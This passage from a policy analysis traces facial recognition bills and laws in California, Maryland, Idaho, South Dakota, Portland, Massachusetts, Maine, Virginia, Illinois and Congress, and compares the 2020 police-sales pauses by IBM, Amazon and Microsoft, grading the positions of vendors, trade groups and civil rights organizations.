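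On June 3 the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill, which ended it. HuffPost noted that this happened during nationwide protests against racism in policing. The protests may have made legislators warier of giving police a legal framework for facial recognition, but the timing alone doesn't show that they changed any votes.

### After the body camera ban expired

The body camera ban expired as scheduled on January 1, 2023. A 2022 bill to make it permanent, SB 1038, failed in the Senate, although Senate staff had found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police. A bill to restore the ban, AB 1034, passed the Assembly in 2023 but stalled before a final Senate vote.

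In 2023 Ting, who had written the ban, proposed safeguards instead in AB 642. The bill let police search for a suspect only with reasonable suspicion of a felony, and it barred them from arresting someone based on a match alone. Police also had to clear the arrest databases they searched of photos of people who had never been charged. People could sue for at least $50,000 per violation, and someone harmed by a biased system could sue its maker.

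AB 642 was much stricter on the detective's search than AB 2261, yet the civil rights groups opposed it too. In *AB 642* (2023), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded more than 50 organizations against the bill. They also recorded that 18 law enforcement groups had withdrawn their support for an earlier version, leaving the League of California Cities and one county supervisor in favor. No vendor appeared on either side, even though the bill exposed vendors to lawsuits.

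The staff especially criticized the bill's accuracy standard, which required a system to score 98% on true positives in NIST's tests. A system could meet the standard while returning 49 wrong candidates along with the right one, and the bill set no limit on false alarms.

Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested in 2020, wrote to oppose AB 642. A face search had matched a blurry store image to his old driver's license photo, and a security consultant who had never seen the thief in person then picked him out of a photo lineup. The search result included a warning in capital letters that it was not grounds for an arrest. A rule against relying on a match alone does not stop police from adding a tainted lineup like this one.

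AB 642 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In 2024 Ting tried again with AB 1814, which kept little more than the rule against relying on a match alone. It passed the Assembly 70 to 0.

The Security Industry Association, which had opposed Washington's safeguards bill in 2020, supported AB 1814, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1814* (2024). AB 1814 put no duties on vendors and required no reports. The association was not on the Senate's list of supporters in July, after the Assembly had added damages of up to $25,000 for a false arrest, but it may simply not have sent the Senate a letter.

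In *AB 1814* (2024), Senate Judiciary Committee staff thought the US Constitution probably already required the bill's main rule. They also wondered how much evidence beyond a match would be enough, and how anyone would learn of a violation when police did not have to tell suspects about the search. In *Weak “Guardrails” on Police Face Recognition Use Make Things Worse* (2024), Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the bill could make matters worse. The bill died in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2024. *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, 2024) counted it as the third such bill California had rejected in five years.

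When the 2024 session ended, California had no statewide rules specifically for police use of facial recognition. Bans remained in San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda and Santa Cruz, though San Francisco police had repeatedly asked neighboring departments to run searches for them. A police spokesman admitted that these requests violated the city's ban, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

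### What defeating AB 2261 gained and lost

Opponents of AB 2261 had a strong case against the introduced version, which would have canceled existing city bans. Their pressure may have helped to remove the preemption clause, though the staff gave their own reasons for removing it. After that, the bill could have canceled the city bans only if a court found implied preemption.

The remaining gain was political, because California did not endorse rules that the ACLU considered too weak, and the legislature stayed free to pass a statewide ban. It has not passed one, and it let the body camera ban lapse. Opponents could not have known this in June 2020, when a statewide ban may have looked more likely than it was.

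When AB 2261 died, Californians lost its proposed rules for businesses. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid was still using facial recognition in hundreds of American stores, and Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento were among the main locations. San Francisco's ban did not apply to Rite Aid. The bill would have required consent or probable cause of a serious crime before the chain could enroll a suspected shoplifter. Rite Aid stopped using the system in July 2020, before the bill could have taken effect, but other shops had no such rule to follow.

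California also went without the reports and audits that AB 2261 would have required. In September 2020, the Los Angeles Times revealed that the city's police had used facial recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009, after years of denying that they had records of its use and sometimes denying that they used it at all. The bill would have required the department to publish a report on its system and to disclose each year how much it used the system. Without such reports, it is hard to test the opponents' main prediction, that a weak law would have spread the technology faster than no law did.

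## Checking whether the same text recurs: other states and cities

In early 2020, four bills outside Washington shared wording with the state's Senate Bill 6280. One was California's AB 2261, and legislators in Maryland, South Dakota and Idaho had introduced the other three by mid-February. Quorum Analytics, a company that tracks legislation, found that the bills matched Washington's "word-for-word in some sections," according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

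Shared wording helps show whether a company only reacted to a bill or also supplied it. When the same sentences appear in states whose legislators had no reason to work together, someone has probably circulated a draft, known as model text. Whoever wrote the draft chose the protections each debate would start from. Sharing drafts is legal and common, and the ACLU also does it.

### Tracing a clause

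Tracing shared text starts with a phrase that two drafters would be unlikely to write independently. "Human review" is too common, since academics had called for human oversight of AI for years. The bills from Idaho, South Dakota and Maryland share two provisions that are much better evidence. Under one, tracking becomes "persistent" once a company has kept a face template for more than 48 hours. The other lists the reasons a shop may enroll someone's face without consent as "shoplifting, fraud, stalking, or domestic violence."

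The table compares the independent testing clauses in the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 492* (2020), the South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to regulate the use of facial recognition technology* (2020) and the Maryland General Assembly's *Facial Recognition Privacy Protection Act* (2020). All three bills call the vendor a "processor."

| Part of the clause | Idaho, HB 492 | South Dakota, SB 185 | Maryland, SB 476 |
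|---|---|---|---|
| How outsiders get access | By a means "chosen by the processor" | Same words | Same words |
| Which tests count | "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" | Same words | Same words |
| What the vendor must fix | "materially unfair performance differences" | "material unfair performance differences" | "material unfair performance differences" |
| Who decides if a test was valid | The vendor, "acting reasonably" | The vendor, "acting reasonably" | The vendor, "by acting reasonably" |
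| Whom the vendor may keep out | "a competitor for competitive purposes" | Same words | Same words |

The bills share their weaknesses too. Each lets the vendor judge whether an unfavorable test was valid, as Washington's bill did when Nguyen introduced it. Each also lets the vendor exclude competitors from testing, though they have the strongest motive to look for faults.

The bills differ where local drafters edited the text, and some edits removed or narrowed requirements. Idaho's bill requires agencies to test a system under real conditions and to mitigate unfair differences between groups. South Dakota's drafters merged the testing rule for agencies with the one for businesses, and the merged rule doesn't require mitigation. Maryland's bill requires vendors to explain a system's limits in plain language only to independent testers, whereas Brad Smith had wanted customers and consumers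 to get that explanation.

The three bills also share Washington's definition of meaningful human review. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology told Quartz that such vague language would not change much. He suggested requiring reviewers to follow guidelines based on a forensic working group's standards for comparing faces. Such guidelines would have covered how a caseworker should compare two photos, which none of these bills did.

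### The preemption clause and its source

The three bills do not simply copy Senate Bill 6280, which covered only government agencies. They also regulate businesses, as Senator Carlyle's privacy bill did in Washington that year, and they cancel local rules. Idaho's bill "supersedes and preempts" local laws on "the development, use, or deployment of facial recognition services." The same words appear in South Dakota's bill, in AB 2261 as introduced, and in the summary of Maryland's bill in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020).

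Microsoft supported the California bill, which contained this preemption clause, but that alone does not show that the company wanted the clause. Four bills have the same wording, so they very likely have a common source. Britt Raybould, a Republican state legislator in Idaho, said she had asked Microsoft for a draft of the Washington bill and used it as her starting point, ETCentric reported. She could have added the clause herself, but that would not explain how the same words reached the other three states. The clause therefore probably came from a draft that Microsoft was sharing. A copy of that draft would settle the question.

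The ACLU's Hawaii chapter reported that a Microsoft lobbyist was circulating a draft of the Washington bill in Hawaii in late 2019. Nguyen introduced Senate Bill 6280 on January 14, 2020. If the chapter was right, and the draft was of that bill rather than the 2019 privacy bill, Microsoft had the text before most of Washington's legislators did. Quartz reported that a Microsoft employee wrote Washington's law. Nguyen, the bill's sponsor, was a Microsoft employee, but a conference committee wrote the version that passed.

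### What happened to the copies

All four bills failed. Idaho's went to a House committee on February 12 and never got a vote, according to Plural Policy's *H 492* (2020). In South Dakota, Senator Kris Langer withdrew her bill 13 days after introducing it, based on the dates in LegiScan's *SD SB185* (2020). Maryland's bill had a hearing on March 11, a week before the legislature adjourned early because of the pandemic, so its failure doesn't show that legislators disliked it.

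Legislators in Hawaii preferred a moratorium to the Washington draft. Hawaii State Legislature's *HB2745 HD1* (2020) would have paused government use, except for existing police use, and restricted private use. It also failed, according to ACLU of Hawaii's *2020 ACLU Hawaii Legislative Wrap* (2020).

Part of the shared text became law in Maryland. A 2020 statute restricting employers' use of facial recognition in job interviews defines the software as technology that "analyzes facial features and is used for recognition or persistent tracking." The Idaho, South Dakota and Maryland bills contain the same words. The definition may not cover a system that stores only numbers derived from facial features, a gap that AB 2261's sponsor closed in that bill with an amendment.

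In 2022 Colorado passed Senate Bill 113, which closely follows Washington's law. Agencies must file a notice and an accountability report, a person must review consequential decisions, and vendors must allow outside tests of their systems. By then anyone could copy Washington's published law, so the resemblance is not evidence that Microsoft supplied a draft.

### Five years of positions in Maryland

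In Maryland, Senator Charles Sydnor, a Democrat, kept returning to facial recognition, and the legislature's records show how each group's position changed. In 2020 he introduced both the safeguards bill, SB 476, and a rival moratorium bill, SB 857. Witnesses in Maryland sign up as favorable, favorable with amendments, unfavorable or informational. "Favorable with amendments" matches the grade "support if amended," so these lists are easier to use than Washington's, where that position could be listed under "Other."

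The table draws on the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2020) and the matching lists for later bills. A dash means the organization did not sign up.

| Bill | Microsoft | Security Industry Association | Police chiefs and sheriffs | Civil rights and defense groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 476 (2020), safeguards | For | Against | – | – |
| SB 857 (2020), moratorium | – | Against | Against | ACLU, Georgetown's privacy center and the immigrant group CASA for |
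| SB 762 (2022), police safeguards | For, with amendments | Against | Against | Innocence Project and public defender for, with amendments |
| SB 192 (2023), police safeguards | For | Against | Against | Public defender for |
| HB 338 (2024), police safeguards | – | For | For | Public defender for; NAACP Legal Defense Fund against |

In Maryland in 2020, Microsoft supported the safeguards bill and did not sign up on the moratorium, according to the General Assembly's list for that bill. It had done the same in Washington a few weeks earlier.

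A witness can be correctly listed as opposing a bill even when the testimony describes a different one. In *Opposition to Senate Bill 476*, Jamali (2020) told senators on behalf of the Security Industry Association that the bill would ban "face surveillance" and take tools away from police immediately. SB 476 contained no such ban and did not use the term. The same committee heard the moratorium bill that day, so the association may have written its testimony with a ban in mind. Its entry for SB 476 should read "oppose," but it gave no reasons related to testing, consent or reports.

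The bill would also have changed less about police work than its critics or supporters implied. Maryland's police already used a state system that compares photos of unknown people with driver's license, inmate and mugshot photos. The Department of Legislative Services noted that the system never scans people in public places. The bill's warrant rule covered only ongoing surveillance, so it would not have applied to these searches. Police would still have had to publish reports and train their staff.

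Sydnor tried again in 2021 with SB 587, which legislators turned into a proposal for a task force. Tolani testified on that bill that Microsoft "strongly supports" safeguards (*Oral Testimony of Pooja Tolani*). She reminded senators that in June 2020 the company had said it would not sell facial recognition to police departments until laws regulated it. The 2020 bill had used the term "recognition" for any attempt to match a face. Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 587* instead defined "identification", a term from the law Washington had enacted in the meantime.

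### What Microsoft asked Maryland to add

Sydnor's 2022 bill, SB 762, dropped the rules for businesses and concentrated on police. It limited searches to driver's license and mugshot databases and prohibited live identification. A match could support probable cause only for the most serious crimes, and only with other evidence.

Microsoft's testimony, *SB 762*, endorsed these limits and asked for two additions. Vendors should have to let outsiders test their systems, and police should have to test a system in the place where they planned to use it, because lighting and camera position affect accuracy. Asking for a new duty on vendors in a bill that apparently had none is stronger evidence of Microsoft's sincerity than supporting a finished text. But the duty would have required little of Microsoft, which already sold its service through an interface that outsiders could test and was not selling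 to police departments at the time.

Microsoft's endorsement of a ban on live identification also went further than Smith's position in 2018, when he wanted to let police follow a specified person with a court order. But Microsoft exaggerated Maryland's novelty when it told senators that the state could become "only the second state" with specific guardrails on police use that protected rights. By then Massachusetts, Maine and Virginia had also restricted police use, and Utah's governor had signed a law on government use a year earlier, according to Utah Legislature's *S.B. 34 Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021).

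The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, also wanted more safeguards. In *POGO Testimony on Maryland Face Recognition Legislation*, the group praised the bill's aims but said it lacked measures essential to protecting the public. The Security Industry Association and police groups opposed the bill and, according to the Maryland General Assembly list for 2023, its successor that year.

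### The Maryland law of 2024

The Maryland General Assembly finally passed *Senate Bill 182* in April 2024, without a dissenting vote. It allows police to use facial recognition only to investigate listed crimes, including violent crimes, trafficking, stalking, and certain weapon and drug offenses, or an act that poses "a substantial and ongoing threat" to public safety or national security. The last category is open to interpretation. A match may not be the only basis for probable cause, and prosecutors may not introduce it at trial. The law also bans live identification and bars police from telling a witness before a lineup that software picked out the suspect. The lineup rule addresses part of what went wrong in the Robert Williams case in Detroit.

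Enforcement is stronger in Maryland than in Washington. Courts must normally exclude a match that police obtained illegally and any evidence derived from it, and anyone can sue to make a police agency comply. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) does not mention damages. Agencies must audit their use of facial recognition every year and report on it.

The Security Industry Association had opposed each of Sydnor's earlier safeguards bills but testified in favor of this one. In *Maryland Set to Enact Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024), the association said it had joined an informal task force with police, a prosecutor and others to develop the bill, and praised the result for adding safeguards "without placing undue limits on investigative tools."

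The position of the police predicts the association's position better than the duties a bill puts on vendors. Whenever both groups signed up on a Maryland bill, they took the same side, and both switched in 2024. The association's move to support could also be explained by the 2024 law putting no duties on vendors. Legislative staff expected that bill to have no effect on small businesses, whereas they had expected SB 476 to have a potentially meaningful one. But the 2022 bill also lacked a testing duty for vendors, since Microsoft had to ask for one, and the association opposed it. The association's members sell to police, so it may have been defending its customers' freedom to use the product as much as its members' freedom from regulation.

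The 2024 law may also suit vendors because it implies that police may buy access to private databases. It requires an agency that contracts for a private system to publish the system's name and describe the databases it searches. The 2022 bill limited police to searching license and mugshot photos, but the staff summary of the 2024 law mentions no such limit.

Civil rights and defense groups disagreed about the bill. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2024) opposed it. Maryland's public defenders supported it, and Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project asked for amendments, according to the Maryland General Assembly list for the Senate version. Alonzo Sawyer, a Maryland man jailed for days after a false match, also signed up in favor. Robert Williams, who had a similar experience, had opposed California's safeguards bill a year earlier, so people harmed by the technology also disagree about whether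 to regulate it or stop it.

Microsoft did not sign up in 2024, according to the Maryland General Assembly list, so it should count as "silent" on the law itself, even though it supported earlier versions for four years.

### Portland bans private use

Portland, Oregon, went further than California's cities. In September 2020 its council barred city agencies from using facial recognition and, in a separate ordinance, barred private companies from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Exceptions covered everyday uses like unlocking a phone. Anyone a company scanned illegally could sue for their losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever was greater.

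Portland's ban on private use affected businesses already using the technology. Jacksons, a convenience store chain, had a system that kept a door locked when a customer's face matched a stored image of someone who had committed a crime against one of its stores. Portland prohibited this, but Maryland's SB 476 would have allowed it if the store posted a notice, had a reasonable suspicion based on a specific incident, and reviewed its database every six months.

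Amazon lobbied Portland while the council was working on the ordinance. Biometric Update's *Amazon launches low-key campaign to derail Portland face-scanning law* cites a OneZero report that the company spent $12,000 in 2019 to oppose the ordinance and had never lobbied the city before. That figure can be checked against Portland's quarterly lobbying reports, though they may not show Amazon's position. Based on OneZero's report, Amazon's grade is "oppose," with a note that the evidence is second-hand.

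Amazon's work against the Portland law was consistent with its earlier positions. Its 2019 guidelines supported notices in public and commercial places, not a ban, and Andy Jassy had rejected a halt to police sales. But the company had said it wanted national legislation, and it was opposing a local law before any national one existed.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also published an opinion article against the ban in a local newspaper. Biometric Update noted that an Amazon vice president was associated with the foundation, as were people in similar positions at Apple and Microsoft. These links are weak evidence of Amazon's position on the ban, and weaker evidence of Apple's and Microsoft's, because a think tank's article doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone connected with it.

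The Security Industry Association called Portland's bans "shortsighted" the day after the council voted. It also says that, as a general policy, it does not support a moratorium or ban.

### Massachusetts and Maine put limits on a single search

Massachusetts legislators approved a near-total ban on police use of facial recognition in December 2020, in a police reform bill. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it, and legislators settled for a rule requiring police to get a court order before a facial recognition search, except in an emergency or to identify a dead person. A judge can grant the order if the search is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. The rule still covers police comparing an old photo with a database.

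A year later the ACLU of Massachusetts testified for a stricter bill. The bill would have required a warrant for a facial recognition search except in emergencies, stopped government agencies from tracking people in places such as schools, libraries and parks, and protected defendants whom police had identified by a search. The Security Industry Association had opposed an earlier Massachusetts bill in October 2019, calling it a "far-reaching" prohibition, and wrote to Boston's city council in June 2020 that a city ban would be "premature."

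Maine passed the strictest statewide law of the period in 2021. It bars state and local agencies from using facial recognition, with narrow exceptions. Police may not run their own searches, but they can ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run one if they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime. The ACLU of Maine campaigned for the law. The law was still in force in May 2026, when Gigafact's *Does SD have any laws about Automatic License Plate Readers?* (2026) cited its limits on government use.

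In Maine, a detective with a picture of someone committing a petty theft could not request a facial recognition search. In Massachusetts the detective would need a judge's approval, and in Washington he could search without approval. Microsoft had called Washington's law an important model, but of the three laws it put the weakest limits on the most common police use of the technology.

### Virginia's near-ban and its reversal

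In 2021 Virginia barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. This was close to a ban, although it did not cover the state police. Legislators reversed it the following year, and since July 2022 local police have been allowed to use the technology for a list of purposes, under the state police's model policy or one at least as strict. They may not use a match as the only basis for probable cause or track people in public in real time. Civil liberties groups wanted to keep the 2021 rule.

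Virginia also required a system to have correctly matched at least 98% of true pairs in a relevant NIST test and to show minimal differences between demographic groups. The same 98% figure, which doesn't limit false matches, appeared a year later in California's AB 642, so clauses from a bill that passed can spread too.

The Security Industry Association published a guide to Virginia's new rules and a collection of successful searches on the same day in March 2022. Both appear to show support, but they came out as the law was being settled and are not testimony on a particular draft. In 2024 the association described Maryland's law as a more robust version of rules like Virginia's.

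### Illinois lets people sue

Illinois has had the strongest rule on private enforcement since 2008, a decade before Microsoft's first call for regulation. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to notify people in writing and get their written release before collecting their fingerprints, scans of their face geometry or certain other biometric data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for actual losses or, if greater, $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act does not apply to government agencies or their contractors, so it does little to limit police searches.

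The act's private right of action has led to settlements with Facebook and Clearview AI without an attorney general having to sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over software that suggested names for faces in users' photos. When the ACLU sued Clearview, the company argued that collecting photos from the web was protected speech, but a judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to its face database.

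The amount of damages became the main dispute. In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the act each time it scans someone without a release, in a case about fingerprint scans at the restaurant chain White Castle. Suppose that an employee scans her face four times a day for 250 working days. That is 1,000 scans, so the minimum damages for negligence would be

$$4 \times 250 \times \$1{,}000 = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

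for one person in one year. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court said that judges could award less, and it invited the legislature to clarify the law.

In August 2024 the governor signed an amendment that limits a person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. The employee's minimum claim fell from $1 million to $1,000. The amendment kept the right to sue and the requirement for a release. A company with 1,000 employees still has a reason to comply, because its total liability would be at least $1 million.

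Business groups had sought to weaken the act for years. In March 2022, the Security Industry Association listed among its articles a Chicago Daily Herald piece titled "Technology Law Needs to Be Updated to Protect Illinoisans." This shows that the association wanted changes more than two years before the amendment, but not that it asked for the change the legislature made. Its entry should read "sought changes to the act," and its position on the 2024 bill should stay blank until a witness slip or letter documents it.

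Companies in other states could see what the Illinois act cost their competitors, which helps explain why the Idaho and South Dakota bills provide that a violation cannot support a private lawsuit "under this chapter or under any other law." Maryland's bill gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce its rules for businesses.

### State laws since 2025

By August 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded laws to restrict the mass collection of biometric data, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025). A Colorado law that took effect in July 2025 requires companies to have a written policy on biometric data and get consent before they collect it. Colorado's attorney general and district attorneys enforce the law, so customers cannot sue companies under it as they can under Illinois law.

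Maryland considered a similar law in 2023. The Maryland General Assembly list for House Bill 33 shows the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, in favor and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, against.

Other new laws are narrower. Hawaii, whose 2020 moratorium bill failed, banned the use of facial recognition with automated traffic enforcement cameras in 2025, according to MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025). South Dakota, where Senator Langer withdrew her bill in 2020, still had no law on surveillance cameras and privacy in May 2026, Gigafact reported.

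## Testing support for a national law: Congress and the pauses in police sales

Companies that sold facial recognition often said they wanted one national law instead of a different law in every state. Congress had still not passed one by August 2025, so that claim can be checked only against failed bills. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from Washington State or Maryland, because a company that praises a bill with little chance of passing is unlikely to have to comply with it. Biometric Update's *More legislation to restrict biometric facial recognition introduced as protesters scan faces* (2019) reported that members of the 2019–2020 Congress had introduced 69 bills to regulate or ban some use of biometric technology by November 2019, and saw almost no chance that any would reach the President before the 2020 election.

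### A consent bill for companies

On March 14, 2019, Senators Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the *Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019* (U.S. Senate, 2019). The bill covered private use and excluded every government body, so it would not have affected police searches. Companies would have needed a person's "individual, voluntary, and explicit" agreement before collecting data about her face, and separate consent before sharing the data with an unrelated company. They could not have refused her service for withholding consent, unless the service needed facial recognition to work.

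This was much stricter than Brad Smith's proposal three months earlier, under which walking past a sign would count as consent. But companies did not need consent for a "security application," which the bill defined broadly as one intended to detect or prevent crime, including shoplifting. A supermarket that gave notice could have scanned every customer to look for thieves, without suspecting any of them. The bill warned against mass scanning, but the warning limited only a separate exemption, for companies that scan a face to check whether the person has consented.

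The supermarket would still have needed consent to pass a suspect's face data to another company. It would also have needed meaningful human review of any final decision that could cause material physical or financial harm, or that a reasonable person might find unexpected or highly offensive. Throwing out a customer because of a false match could well meet that test. But the bill did not define meaningful human review, and it left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to define which decisions were harmful or offensive.

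The independent testing clause covered only facial recognition offered as an online service, as in Washington's 2019 privacy bill. A company could have complied by giving access to a single outside tester, and it would not have had to fix any problems the tester found.

The FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced the bill. It had no private right of action, and lawyers at the firm Proskauer did not expect it to lead to a wave of lawsuits like the one in Illinois (*Bipartisan Facial Recognition Privacy Bill Introduced in Congress*, 2019).

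The bill would have preserved any state law that the FTC found gave people greater protection, and a separate section said that the act would not limit any privacy provision in state law. The bills that legislators in Idaho and South Dakota introduced a year later took the opposite approach and canceled local rules. Illinois residents would very likely have kept their right to sue. Companies would still have faced up to 50 state laws on top of the federal one, so a national law of this kind would not have solved the problem that Amazon's Andy Jassy complained about.

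### How far Microsoft endorsed it

The sponsors' announcement, *Schatz, Blunt Introduce Bipartisan Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act* (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2019), included a comment from Smith. He said the bill had "started an important conversation" and that Microsoft was encouraged by the senators' efforts and looked forward to working with them on "balanced policy." Smart Cities Dive (2019) described this as "immediate support."

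Smith praised the sponsors, but he neither asked Congress to pass their text nor named any changes he wanted. His phrase "balanced policy" suggests he thought the text needed work. The entry belongs somewhere between neutral and support, with the quotation attached.

Microsoft welcomed the senators' federal bill, which required individual consent. On April 6, about three weeks after the senators introduced it, the company testified against the state House committee's version of the Washington Privacy Act, which also required individual consent.

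Unlike the federal bill, Washington's let people sue and barred companies from using facial recognition for profiling, and Microsoft may have objected mainly to those parts. But Washington's bill was close to a vote, while the Senate had not acted on the federal one, which is a reason to give the state testimony more weight.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticized Washington's bill in February, also supplied a positive comment for the senators' announcement. Its vice president for policy, Chris Calabrese, claimed only that the bill would help Americans "know more" about how businesses use the technology.

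ProPublica's *Lobbying by Facefirst, Inc* shows that FaceFirst, a facial recognition vendor, hired a former chief of staff to Representative John Katko to lobby on the bill. The filing doesn't show what position FaceFirst took, so its entry should read "lobbied, position unknown." The Senate took no action on the bill after the day Blunt and Schatz introduced it, according to ProPublica's *S.847* (2019), so the lobbying had little to influence.

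### A warrant bill for federal agents

In May 2019 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform held a hearing on government use of facial recognition. In the transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), the Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, and the senior Republican, Jim Jordan, agreed that the technology was virtually unregulated and that this was a problem. Cummings had walked the streets of Baltimore during the 2015 protests over Freddie Gray's death, and later learned that police had used facial recognition to find and arrest protesters.

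None of the committee's five witnesses came from a company that sold the technology. Joy Buolamwini, who had asked Smith in Davos that January about a moratorium, asked Congress for one on police use. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, testified that Fourth Amendment cases would move too slowly to protect people and that Congress therefore had to act. This was a good answer to Amazon's guidelines, in which the company had proposed no warrant rule and noted only that the Fourth Amendment might apply.

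Senators Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and Mike Lee (R-Utah) introduced the Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act on November 14, 2019. Except in an emergency, federal agents would have needed a warrant, based on probable cause, to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of a person in public. Warrants would have lasted at most 30 days, and judges would have had to report each application they granted or refused. The bill also required human review and testing, and it let courts provide remedies for improper use, according to BillTrack50's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019* (2019).

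The bill required a warrant only for tracking that lasted more than 72 hours, as Reason's *Senators Introduce Bill To Limit Facial Recognition Technology* pointed out. Agents could also have identified someone from a photo without a warrant, provided that they did not go on to track her. The 72-hour threshold made the bill weaker than what Microsoft had asked for. Smith's 2018 proposal had no minimum period, though the word "ongoing" implies that some time has to pass.

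Microsoft backed this bill anyway, and more firmly than the consent bill. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, said the company supported the senators' "bipartisan leadership" and praised each of the bill's rules on human review, testing and warrants. These statements meet the standard for a grade of "support." The bill would have required little of Microsoft because the duties fell on federal agencies.

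The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that later opposed Portland's ban, also endorsed the bill. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, called it a "welcome alternative to bans and moratoriums." Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, supported it on similar grounds. Security companies had also urged regulation of facial recognition in general, according to Security Today (2019), but that does not show where they stood on this bill.

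The ACLU and Fight for the Future had misgivings about the bill. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future told CNET that it had "gaping loopholes" and fell "utterly short." On the day the senators introduced it, activists from her group walked around Washington, D.C., scanning nearly 14,000 faces with Amazon's Rekognition to show that anyone could do it. The activists wanted a ban on government use of facial recognition, but the bill would have explicitly permitted the most common kind of government use.

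The bill applied only to federal agencies, so it would not have affected state laws or local police. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, where it died at the end of 2020.

### Three announcements in four days

In June 2020, during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a halt involving facial recognition. The companies promised different things, though news reports often treated the three announcements as one event.

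| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 8 | June 10 | June 11 |
| What it stopped | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Police use of its facial recognition technology | Selling facial recognition to US police departments |
| Customers affected | All | Police, without a definition | US police departments, of which it had none |
| Duration | Indefinite | One year | Until there is a national law |
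| Condition for ending it | None given | The year running out | A law "grounded in human rights" |
| Left open | Software for a specific purpose | Federal agencies, existing contracts | Federal agencies |

IBM went furthest. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the decision in a letter to five members of Congress. The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter in full. Krishna called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology. The question of "whether" was new for IBM, which seven months earlier had argued against bans and proposed rules for police use. The ACLU of Washington had insisted since 2018 that the public should settle that question first. IBM did not call for a ban, though, and because its decision covered only "general purpose" products, it could still build a system for a particular customer.

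Amazon's 102-word announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, allowed three organizations that look for trafficking victims and missing children to keep using the software. Amazon hoped that the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules," but the pause would end after a year even if Congress did nothing.

Microsoft's pause, by contrast, had a condition instead of an end date. Smith announced it at an online event (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). It was also the easiest of the three to make, because the company had no police departments as customers. Amazon did have some, although Jassy had said in 2019 that he didn't think the company knew how many.

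Smith also said that the country would not necessarily be better off if all responsible companies left the market to less scrupulous ones. This is a fair argument for a law, but it also applies to his own company's pause, because Clearview AI, NEC and other suppliers had not stopped selling.

The Project On Government Oversight's *What Comes After Big Tech's Halt in Facial Recognition Sales?* found it significant that sellers now considered the problems serious enough to ask for regulation. But Microsoft had been asking since 2018, and Amazon and IBM since 2019, so the new development was that they had given up some sales in the meantime.

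### The federal agencies Smith left out

A week after Microsoft's announcement, an interviewer asked Smith whether it covered federal law enforcement, and he would not commit to that, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. He said Microsoft had no federal law enforcement customers and would not let anyone use its technology in ways that put fundamental rights at risk. He added that the federal government does much more than law enforcement.

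The question came up because the ACLU had just released emails from a lawsuit against the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The emails showed that Microsoft had tried to sell the agency its facial recognition product between September 2017 and December 2018, in efforts that included a pilot and staff training. By November 2018 the DEA had tried the product but had not bought it because of criticism of the FBI's use of similar technology.

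Smith published both of his 2018 posts calling for regulation during those months. This was consistent with his position, since he had never promised to stop selling to governments and had proposed rules for exactly this kind of customer. But the pledge, as announced, applied to "police" and would not have prevented Microsoft's only known attempt to sell to an American drug enforcement agency, because that agency was federal.

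The emails also show that evidence about a sales pause can come from the buyer's side. A pause is a company's private policy, so it doesn't leave behind witness lists and amendments as a bill does. Microsoft declined to publish the criteria its internal committee used to decide on sensitive sales. Outsiders mostly learn what a vendor sold from its buyers, through contracts, public records requests and lawsuits.

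In response to the pledge, Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, wrote on Twitter that the government should bar Microsoft from federal contracts, and President Trump reposted the message.

### Replies from the ACLU and Representative Gomez

The ACLU welcomed each pause and asked the companies to go further. In its reply to Amazon (ACLU, 2020), Nicole Ozer of the Northern California affiliate said the threat to civil liberties would not disappear in a year. She wanted Amazon to stop all law enforcement use until the dangers were fully addressed, and to press Congress and state legislatures to do the same.

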